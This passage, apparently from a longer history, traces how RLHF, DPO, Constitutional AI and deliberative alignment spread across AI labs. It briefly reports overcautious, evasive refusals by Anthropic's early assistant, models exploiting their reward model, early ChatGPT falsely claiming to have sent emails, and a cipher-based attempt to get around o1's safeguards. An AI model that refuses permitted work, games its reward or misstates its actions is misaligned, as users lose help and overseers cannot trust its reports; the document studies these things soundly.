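The paper describes some of that reinvention. Meta collected comparisons every week and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It did not use PPO until after the fourth version. Before then, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. At first, each version learned only from answers by the one before it. When the researchers read the third version's output, they noticed that it was worse at writing rhyming poems. They brought back the best answers from all the earlier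 versions, and the problem went away.

The team also changed the reward model's formula. Meta's labelers recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-point scale, and Touvron and colleagues used this to set a margin, *m*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In the earlier example, the chosen answer scored 1.0 more than the rejected one, and the loss was 0.31. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss for the same scores to −log σ(0), or 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart when the labeler saw a big difference. Following Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta also trained a separate reward model for each.

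The papers had not fully convinced the team that RLHF was worth the trouble. Scialom knew that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on it, but at first he and most of the researchers around him considered human-written answers the gold standard and preferences just cheaper to collect. Then the team compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. It stopped buying written answers at 27,540 and spent more on comparisons. Scialom came to think that a model trained to imitate people also copies their poor answers, while one that learns from comparisons can become better than any of its labelers.

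ChatGPT, a competitor's product, convinced Meta that language models deserved a large team and a large budget, which no paper or researcher arriving from another organization had done. Ross Taylor, who had led Meta's earlier science model, Galactica, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that language models had not been a company priority before ChatGPT. Scialom recalled that once it was out, Meta's leadership wanted an equivalent as soon as possible.

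By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each described using RLHF in their own publications, and Chinese developers were also adopting it. There is less evidence about the newest models, because companies rarely publish how they combine human comparisons with AI feedback and other training. The algorithm has also changed. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used its preference data for DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

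### Would others have developed it anyway?

In early 2023, Christiano argued online with Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, about whether RLHF had done more harm than good. Both worried that AI was advancing too fast to be safe. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and owed most of its success to RLHF. If so, researchers who had developed the method for safety reasons had sped up AI development.

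Christiano replied that someone would have done it without them. He said John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. He also thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, and the difference looked modest. If other companies didn't adopt RLHF, he said, it would be because some cruder method worked just as well.

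Habryka pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built an RLHF pipeline in the years before ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but Habryka didn't count it because it had much of the same staff. Schulman was a poor example too, since he also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams that did not originate in Christiano's circle.

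The claim about other labs was too strong. DeepMind trained Sparrow with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, and also used human feedback on GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. But Leike and Irving, two of Christiano's co-authors, had both worked at DeepMind, so DeepMind fails Habryka's test of independence for much the same reason as Anthropic.

Meta passes that test, and it had a working pipeline less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. This supports Christiano's view that other people were capable of building one. It is much weaker evidence that they would have tried, because Meta was reacting to ChatGPT. The one possible exception is a follow-up to Galactica, which Scialom called Meta's first RLHF annotation project. His team was preparing it around the time ChatGPT appeared. If the plans came first, Meta was already moving toward RLHF, though with a small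 team and little support from leadership.

The evidence on whether supervised training would have done as well mostly favors Habryka. InstructGPT beat its supervised version 73% of the time, a large gap, and Meta's team came to favor comparisons after trying both. Habryka also cited the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but that example is weak because it rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Meta's later switch to DPO gives Christiano some support because it shows that "something equally good" did exist. But DPO still learns from human preferences, and its inventors were trying to simplify RLHF.

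Christiano's and Habryka's views ended up closer than they began. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka put the delay at eight to 16 weeks. Neither number came from a model that anyone could check. Meta took only months to build RLHF once its leadership wanted it, so the length of any delay would have depended mainly on how soon another company wanted it.

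## What the RLHF papers leave out, and how outsiders tried to reproduce the method

Meta had the money and experience to work out the missing details of RLHF for itself. University groups, volunteers and small companies had much less of both, and worked from the papers, some of OpenAI's old code and whatever preference data they could download. Several of them tried to repeat OpenAI's results and wrote down what went wrong.

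### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

The most thorough attempt was the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's Reddit summarizer by Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and the Chinese games company NetEase. They trained open models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the training with four random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the examples, to avoid relying on one lucky run. Larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had found. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, it chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

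The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model, though this is less impressive because both are more than twice its size. At 1B, the size closest to OpenAI's, two of the runs ended up producing the summaries without spaces.

The team listed more than 20 details of the method. Many take only a line or two of code, and with a mistake in one of them, training often finishes without an error message but produces a worse model.

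Dropout is a good example. This common training trick switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. It interferes with PPO. After the model has written an answer, PPO looks at each token (a word or piece of a word) and computes

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{probability the model gives the token now}}{\text{probability it gave when it wrote the token}}$$

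PPO keeps updates small by tracking the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and it stops encouraging a change once the ratio goes outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Before the first update, the model hasn't changed, so the ratio should be exactly 1. But with dropout on, the same model might give a token a probability of 0.30 on one pass and 0.21 on the next. The ratio would then be 0.7, and PPO would treat noise as a real change. Dropout makes the KL penalty unreliable for the same reason. Turning dropout off fixes both problems. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that they did this, but in an eight-word sentence that is easy to miss.

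A model also has to learn when to stop writing, so each training example ends with a special end-of-text token. Examples in a batch must be the same length, so programmers fill out the shorter ones with padding tokens, which training ignores. GPT-2 has no padding token, and many people use the end-of-text token instead. Training then ignores the real end-of-text token along with the padding, and the model often keeps writing after the summary should have ended. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their models learned to stop.

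The end-of-text token also matters when the reward model scores a summary. The model produces a number at every token, but training corrects only the number at the end-of-text token, so the others are meaningless. In one example, the score at that token was 0.65. Code that read the score one or two tokens too early would have got 0.24 or −1.83.

A summary without an ending has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which also encouraged the model to be brief. They had to infer this step from OpenAI's released model, whose summaries always ended within 48 tokens, and from an older OpenAI project that had used a similar penalty. They also had to guess how OpenAI got a million training episodes from a dataset of 116,722 posts, and assumed that it had gone through the posts between eight and nine times.

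OpenAI's paper and code give different distributions for the random weights that the reward model's last layer starts with. For a model of width *d*, the paper has N(0, 1/(*d*+1)) and the code has N(0, 1/√(*d*+1)). Huang and colleagues called this a typo, but it may only be a difference in notation, because some writers put the variance in that position and others put its square root, the standard deviation. Programmers usually enter a standard deviation, so for a model 2,048 units wide, anyone who entered the printed value as the standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small.

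Some of OpenAI's precautions turned out to be unnecessary, like the precisely machined electrodes of the TEA laser. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately for each of the three steps, while Huang and colleagues used the same one throughout.

### Earlier attempts

In an earlier, smaller reproduction, published in October 2023, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face repeated OpenAI's 2019 experiments on cheerful and descriptive writing, and their training curves closely matched the originals. They had OpenAI's code, but some of the original data was lost or corrupted. They could run the code on only one type of machine, which Amazon rented out for about $31 an hour.

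When the team rewrote the code in the PyTorch framework, the first updates came out too large. The cause was Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradients plus a small constant, ε. OpenAI had used TensorFlow, which adds ε unchanged. PyTorch in effect multiplies ε by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where *t* is the step number and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first step this shrinks ε to about 3% of its set value, and the smaller divisor makes the update larger. Early in training, PPO's largest ratio of new to old probabilities was 1.81 in the PyTorch version, compared with 1.23 in OpenAI's code. The team then wrote its own copy of TensorFlow's Adam and got 1.25.

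Collins would probably have classed the version of Adam that OpenAI used as unrecognized knowledge. OpenAI's staff had no reason to mention it, because it only mattered to someone who changed frameworks.

The Hugging Face team did not try to reproduce the 2019 summaries in full. A run took almost four days and so cost about $3,000, and the training was brittle. The reward went up, but the team struggled to reproduce the careful copying that OpenAI had reported.

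CarperAI, a group that grew out of the volunteer collective EleutherAI, worked at a larger scale. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) presented CarperAI's RLHF software and what they called the first known open replications of several RLHF models. They rebuilt OpenAI's summarizer and Anthropic's helpful assistant, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. Human annotators preferred their 6B and 20B summarizers more than 70% of the time over versions with only supervised training. Huang and colleagues were therefore first only in reproducing how the results improved with model size. But CarperAI compared each model with its own supervised version, so although the results show that PPO helped, they don't show whether the models were as good as OpenAI's.

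CarperAI's problems were partly different. Havrilla and colleagues needed batches of at least 128 examples to keep training stable. If they trained for too long or set the KL penalty too low, the model learned to exploit the reward model, so they had to stop early. Louis Castricato, the group's founder, said in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF* that the biggest PPO runs, at 70 to 100 billion parameters, took about 100 GPUs and what he called an insane number of tricks. One trick was to train the value function, the part of PPO that predicts the final reward, on its own before training the rest.

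The outsiders also didn't agree on the details. An early tutorial for CarperAI's software, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, used the end-of-text token as padding in its reward model. It also averaged the loss over all the tokens after the two summaries diverged, instead of using only the end-of-text token. Its model's reward still rose during training. Some departures from OpenAI's procedure could evidently be harmless, but outsiders had to use computing time to find out which. In China, researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance worked on similar problems and published *Secrets of RLHF* in 2023.

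In the OpenAssistant project, more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and ranked the replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). These rankings were poorly suited to RLHF because they compared replies written by people, whereas RLHF normally uses rankings of a model's own replies. The team used the data to train a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model, with and without RLHF.

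| Test (higher is better) | Supervised training only | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average on language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Vicuna Elo, a rating as a chatbot | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 0.20 | 0.15 |

RLHF clearly helped OpenAssistant's model on only one of the four tests and made it worse at programming. OpenAI's labelers had ranked answers written by the model in training. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked messages written by other volunteers, because the project already collected those rankings for quality control. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this difference explained at least part of the disappointing result, though they hadn't yet tested it. They knew from the InstructGPT paper what OpenAI had done, but the paper didn't show how much it mattered that the ranked answers came from the model itself.

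### Buying preference data

A reward model has to score whatever the model in training writes, including that model's characteristic mistakes. Researchers therefore want "on-policy" preference data, which here means comparisons between answers from the model in training or a closely related one. A lab can't simply buy a finished dataset, because the data it needs depends on a model it is still changing.

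Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives an unusually frank account of how labs get this data. A lab first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors have a limited supply of labelers and favor customers with big budgets or famous names, so access depends a good deal on personal connections. The lab and vendor then agree on detailed instructions. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the lab has to book weeks ahead.

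A small contract for comparison data might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with a new batch each week. In the early weeks, the lab inspects the data and works with the vendor to adjust the instructions, and it expects to throw out a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

This works only if the lab can train on each batch, test the result and give the labelers a new model within days. A team doing it for the first time may be too slow, and then it spends the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks labs have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. An engineer who had been through one of these contracts could save a new employer a lot of money, perhaps more than one who knew every PPO setting.

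Outsiders can learn little of this from published data, because little is available. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This seems right for recent, competitive models, but OpenAssistant is an earlier exception, having released its models, rankings and labeling guidelines in 2023. *HelpSteer2* (2024), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that a model fine-tuned on OpenAssistant's conversations alone was weak compared with Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, probably because the quality of the replies was uneven. Lambert counts NVIDIA's own HelpSteer collections as the largest recent releases of human preferences, but NVIDIA publishes much, not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, as he told a Harvard class in *Open Language Models* (2026).

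Contracts, as well as secrecy, can keep preference data from being published. When Lambert worked at Hugging Face, the company bought preference data that it planned to release. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Lambert recalled that contract terms and legal discussions slowed or stopped several of these releases. Vendors make their money by selling data, and their standard contracts often forbid customers to publish it.

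Vendors that serve several labs could also spread know-how between them. In the interview with Castricato, Lambert made an educated guess that a lab's choice of vendor hardly mattered, because the instructions and workforces were probably similar everywhere. If so, labs could end up with similar ideas of a good answer without hiring each other's staff. Published instructions could have the same effect. CarperAI, for example, adapted its definitions of correct and harmful answers from the labeling guide that OpenAI had released for InstructGPT.

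Vendors also don't seem to pass on the rest of the recipe, since first-time customers would struggle less if they did. A vendor can show a new customer how to write instructions for labelers, but it doesn't run the training, so it can teach little about how to use the data.

### How strong is the moat?

In the 2024 interview, Patel asked Schulman whether better post-training was a moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Schulman called it "something of a moat". He said it took many skilled people and accumulated research, and that the companies most serious about pretraining also seemed the most serious about post-training.

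One of Schulman's stories gives an example of such knowledge. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. OpenAI fixed this with roughly 30 training examples explaining that the model couldn't do such things, and the correction carried over to many other abilities the examples didn't cover. Someone who hadn't seen so few examples work might have ordered thousands.

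Schulman added that copying weakens this competitive advantage. A company can train on another model's answers or have that model compare answers from the company's own model. These comparisons supply the on-policy data that OpenAssistant lacked. Schulman thought that the largest companies probably avoided both methods, out of pride and because of other companies' terms of service.

There was also a legitimate way to avoid many of the technical problems: DPO, the method from Stanford that needs neither a reward model nor PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the quantity that RLHF maximizes, the reward minus β times the KL divergence. For any reward *r*, researchers already had a formula for the model π that does best on this measure:

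$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to a given prompt, and π_ref is the starting model. An answer with a higher reward becomes more likely than it was at the start, and a larger β makes the change smaller. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so it is impractical to compute.

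Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same *Z*, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the loss for DPO:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

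Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer four times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected answer half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.39 and −0.69, so the difference is 2.08, and multiplying by β gives 0.21. σ(0.21) is 0.55, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.59. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the loss was 0.69. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight in the next update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

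Programmers using DPO don't have to find the right token for the score or protect PPO's ratio from dropout. DPO also needs far less hardware. PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory and has to generate new answers throughout training. Castricato pointed out that DPO needs only one model in memory if the programmer computes the starting model's probabilities in advance. It then needs about as much hardware as ordinary fine-tuning, which hobbyists do on gaming graphics cards.

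Schulman told Patel that researchers tend to forget methods that are hard to implement, and DPO had the advantage of being easy to implement. Timing may also have helped. CarperAI's software already included implicit language Q-learning, an older method that, like DPO, learned from a fixed set of data. In the group's tests, it came close to PPO's performance at a fraction of the cost. Castricato thought it would have become what DPO became if it had appeared a week after ChatGPT, though it was less simple than DPO and had some stability problems.

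DPO produces worse results than PPO, though apparently not by much. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO, but only with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues found that the scores implied by DPO predicted labelers' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. When Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI compared the two methods on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points to the average score, according to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. People in industry had told Lambert privately that PPO's advantage was well over 5%. Either they had know-how that the institute lacked, or they were using different tests.

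The same experiments suggest that data mattered more than the algorithm. DPO gained 1.3 points with Anthropic's public comparisons and 2.9 with UltraFeedback, a better dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4, not from people. Lambert writes that many new teams now skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. These teams don't need the vendors, the six-week contracts or much of the experience required to manage them, but they depend on whoever trained the model that does the judging.

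*Tulu 3* (2024) combined these shortcuts. It notes that the developers of most successful models had disclosed little about their post-training data, code or recipes. Lambert's team released all three for its own models, and used DPO with preference judgments from GPT-4o. Newcomers could now start from a complete, working recipe instead of guessing which details mattered. However, it was not OpenAI's or Anthropic's recipe, and it did not include their human preference data.

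### The gap in 2026

The best open models are now three to four months behind closed ones by the usual measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days it took open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical lag at about four months.

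These figures don't measure how much of the labs' know-how has spread. A model's score also depends on pretraining and computing power, and a developer can release a model's weights without revealing how it was trained. Someone who downloads Kimi, for example, gets the results of Moonshot's post-training but can't repeat it from the weights alone. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. If the accusations of distillation are correct, some developers caught up partly by training on answers from the models they were trying to match.

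## Constitution-style training and AI feedback: a technique that spread mainly in writing

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which needs much less of the human data that made RLHF hard to copy. Google researchers were testing the idea within a year, and DeepSeek used it a year after that, apparently without help from anyone who had worked on it at Anthropic.

### How Constitutional AI works

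In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to fix Anthropic's RLHF assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial subjects and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. It had learned to do this because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The team also wanted to be able to change the assistant's goals without collecting new labels each time.

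The method starts with a model that has been trained with RLHF to be helpful but has not been trained to avoid harm. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then told it to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next they told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.

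The team wrote 16 principles, each a pair of instructions, one to criticize an answer and one to rewrite it. It ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting on each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, drawing a principle at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the roughly 730,000 revised answers, along with about 270,000 ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful. The training examples paired each revised answer with its prompt and left out the critique and the principle.

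Reinforcement learning came next. It worked as in RLHF, except that a model judged which answers were harmful. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi question. Answer A refuses and suggests asking the neighbor for the password, and answer B just refuses. A separate feedback model reads both, along with a principle from another set of 16. One of these asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model has to choose A or B, and the researchers record how probable it finds each letter. If it finds A three times as probable as B, then *p*, the label for A, is 0.75. The loss for the reward model becomes

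$$\text{loss} = -p\,\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary RLHF loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. If *p* is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 3, or about 1.10, and rises if the gap widens further. The judge's uncertainty therefore limits how far training pushes the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

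They also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This improved its judgment, but it was nearly always certain by the end of its reasoning. At a *p* of 0.99 the best gap is 4.6, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. To correct this, the team limited *p* to between 0.4 and 0.6, which holds the gap to 0.41.

The process still relied on human judgment. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the model that wrote the critiques had already been trained with RLHF.

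### What the experiments showed

In side-by-side conversations, crowdworkers rated the new assistant significantly more harmless than Anthropic's RLHF models, with little loss of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive and usually explained why it objected to a request.

But the comparison was biased in its favor. Anthropic told crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the RLHF assistant had learned from older labels collected without that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better definition of harmlessness, and human labels collected under the new instruction might have produced much of the same improvement.

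Too much training also made some models harsh or led them to add stock reassurance to their answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model answered that the idea was false and harmful, then added that the user was "valued and worthy".

A newcomer who got other parts of the method slightly wrong would probably still have had a working method, which was not true of PPO. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. With the largest models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made hardly any difference. The number of principles did not noticeably affect the harmlessness scores either, although Bai and colleagues thought that more principles made the answers more varied.

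### Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which Anthropic had not done. They used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of answers, and trained a much smaller version on those labels. The pairs came from OpenAI's public summarization data and Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which already had human labels. So they could train one model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's, and ask people to compare the two with a model that had received only supervised training.

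| Human evaluation | Supervised training only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI feedback in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The advantage on harmlessness is large, but that test used Anthropic's older human labels. It shows that feedback from PaLM 2 worked better for training than that dataset, but not that models judge harm better than people do. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

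They also found that the judging model's preference depended partly on which answer came first, especially with smaller models, so they asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. In another experiment, they dropped the reward model and had PaLM 2 score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The final score was an average weighted by the probability PaLM 2 gave each number, so a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8 produced a score of 7.1. People preferred summaries from this version to the supervised model's 74% of the time.

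The study adopted AI feedback from Constitutional AI but not its critiques, revisions or constitution. PaLM 2 received instructions about what makes a good answer, much like those a human labeler would get.

Google came closer to the full method with its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023), published that December, described a way to create safety training data that was loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. The model revised answers and chose between candidate answers using versions of Google's content policies instead of Anthropic's principles.

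The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explicitly credits Anthropic's paper and describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for questions with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. DeepSeek-V3 itself was the judge, voting several times on each question. On RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 with a single judgment and 89.6 with six votes. The best Claude model in the comparison scored 88.7.

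DeepSeek wrote that the approach had significantly improved its model's performance in subjective evaluations. But it didn't publish the principles or any figures for the same model without them, so outsiders can't tell what the principles were or how much they contributed.

In July 2025, Moonshot published the principles that it used for Kimi K2. K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Some criteria were broad, such as clarity and relevance, while narrower ones barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, or from explaining why they were good answers. Moonshot first used a mixture of public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, it kept training K2's judgment on tasks with checkable answers so that the judge would improve along with the model. Moonshot acknowledged that K2 might sound more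 certain than it should because the rubrics penalized disclaimers and hedging.

This fits the definition of constitution-style training, but Moonshot did not cite Constitutional AI. Lambert treats rubrics as an outgrowth of AI feedback, which began with comparisons between pairs of answers and later spread to testing models and to rewards for tasks without checkable answers. By 2025 any developer could have come across the idea in dozens of places. Moonshot may have taken it from Anthropic's paper or from someone else's version of it, or may have had no particular source.

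### Why a paper was nearly enough

Readers of an RLHF paper still have to build their own labeling operation, but the equivalent parts of Constitutional AI are text that they can copy. Anthropic printed the principles and put them online with the example critiques, revisions and comparisons it had used as prompts. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, and some of the examples corrected this. Anyone could paste in the examples and avoid the error without knowing why they were included.

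The method also left the rest of the RLHF pipeline unchanged, so a lab that could already train on human comparisons only had to change where some of them came from. If the results were poor, it could rewrite a principle and generate new labels without negotiating with a vendor. Bai and colleagues pointed out that the supervised stage might be especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning.

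But a lab did need a model good enough to judge responses, and in 2022 few organizations outside the largest labs had one. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek could use its own, and smaller groups could rent or download one. The growing availability of capable models probably helped this technique spread as much as the paper did. The two-year wait before DeepSeek's report is easier to explain by the earlier shortage of such models than by difficulty in understanding the method.

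Companies that adopted Anthropic's method borrowed its procedure far more than its principles, so using the method did not commit them to Anthropic's idea of good behavior. Google substituted its own content policies, and Moonshot wrote rules about tone and style.

The author lists mostly support the view that the technique spread in writing. Google's RLAIF study had 11 authors, none of whom had worked on the Constitutional AI paper, and neither had any of Kimi K2's listed contributors. DeepSeek has hired mostly within China and credited the paper. The evidence is less clear for Gemini, because two of the Constitutional AI authors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, had come to Anthropic from Google and later went back, so Google may have learned about the technique from them as well as from the paper.

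### Sparrow, deliberative alignment and the people who moved

DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on written rules, three months before Anthropic described its own. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behavior into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They asked raters to try to get Sparrow to break a particular rule, then to judge whether it had. After training, raters succeeded in 8% of these conversations.

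DeepMind used those verdicts to train a reward model that estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. This was already close to Anthropic's feedback model, which chose between two answers based on a principle. The main difference was that DeepMind trained its model on human verdicts, while Anthropic prompted a pretrained model with a few examples.

Anthropic knew about Sparrow. Bai and colleagues cited it and wrote that their own principles were less carefully designed. They also thanked Maja Trebacz, one of Sparrow's four lead authors, for comments on their draft. The labs therefore had some personal contact before this technique appeared in print, though commenting on a draft is very different from supplying the idea. According to their contribution statement, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic developed the main ideas in discussions with Yuntao Bai and Amanda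 Askell.

The stronger case for a researcher having carried the technique to a new organization involves OpenAI. Amelia Glaese, the first of Sparrow's lead authors, was working there by December 2024 and was the last of 15 authors on OpenAI's paper about deliberative alignment, a method for models that reason in writing before they answer.

According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), training starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. OpenAI gives the model a difficult request along with the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons through the policy before answering. A reward model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to learn to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

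In one example, a user used a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the message in its reasoning, recalled that it should not help people break the law, and refused.

| | Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) | Deliberative alignment (OpenAI, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 23 rules | 16 principles for revising answers, 16 for comparing them | Safety policies, sorted by type of request |
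| Who first judges the answers | Human raters | A language model | A reward model that reads the policy |
| Imitated in fine-tuning | Answers that raters preferred, from conversations that broke no rule | Revised answers | Reasoning about the policy, followed by an answer |
| Does the model learn the text itself? | No, only its effect on rewards | No, only its effect on answers and rewards | Yes |

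OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards and refused fewer harmless requests. However, the two models differed in more than their safety training. o1 can reason before answering, which might have improved its results even with an older safety training method.

Glaese could have brought to OpenAI the practice of breaking good behavior into written rules and having a judge check each answer against the rule that applies. Deliberative alignment does something similar, but the Sparrow and Constitutional AI papers had both been public for more than two years by then. In its announcement, OpenAI compared the method with Constitutional AI and did not mention Sparrow. The most distinctive step, teaching a model to reason about a policy it can no longer see, comes from neither earlier method. As an author on both projects, Glaese plausibly brought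 some experience from DeepMind to OpenAI, but the public record doesn't show what it contributed.

Andrea Vallone, who also co-wrote the paper, later took the same kind of experience to Anthropic. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Field (2026) reported the move on January 15, 2026, in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*.

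OpenAI had published the outline of deliberative alignment 13 months earlier, so Anthropic didn't need Vallone to explain it. Vallone's more recent work is more likely to have produced knowledge that only a person could bring. Over the previous year, Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how a model should respond to users who depend on it emotionally or show early signs of mental distress, a question Vallone said had "almost no established precedents". With so little to read, hiring the person who led the research may be the quickest way to learn from it.

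### Publishing the rules themselves

Both companies have also published long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and later put it in the public domain. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, too soon after Vallone's arrival for Vallone to have contributed much. Askell was the main author, and Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote substantial parts. Anthropic released it under CC0, a license that lets anyone copy, change or train on the text without permission.

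These documents describe behavior in far more detail than the 16 principles of 2022, but they give much less information about training than the 2022 paper did. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers. It hasn't said how many, how it mixes them with other data, or how it checks that the training worked. The 2022 paper gave numbers for most of this. A competitor with only the new constitution would know how Anthropic wants Claude to behave but would have to work out the training method itself.

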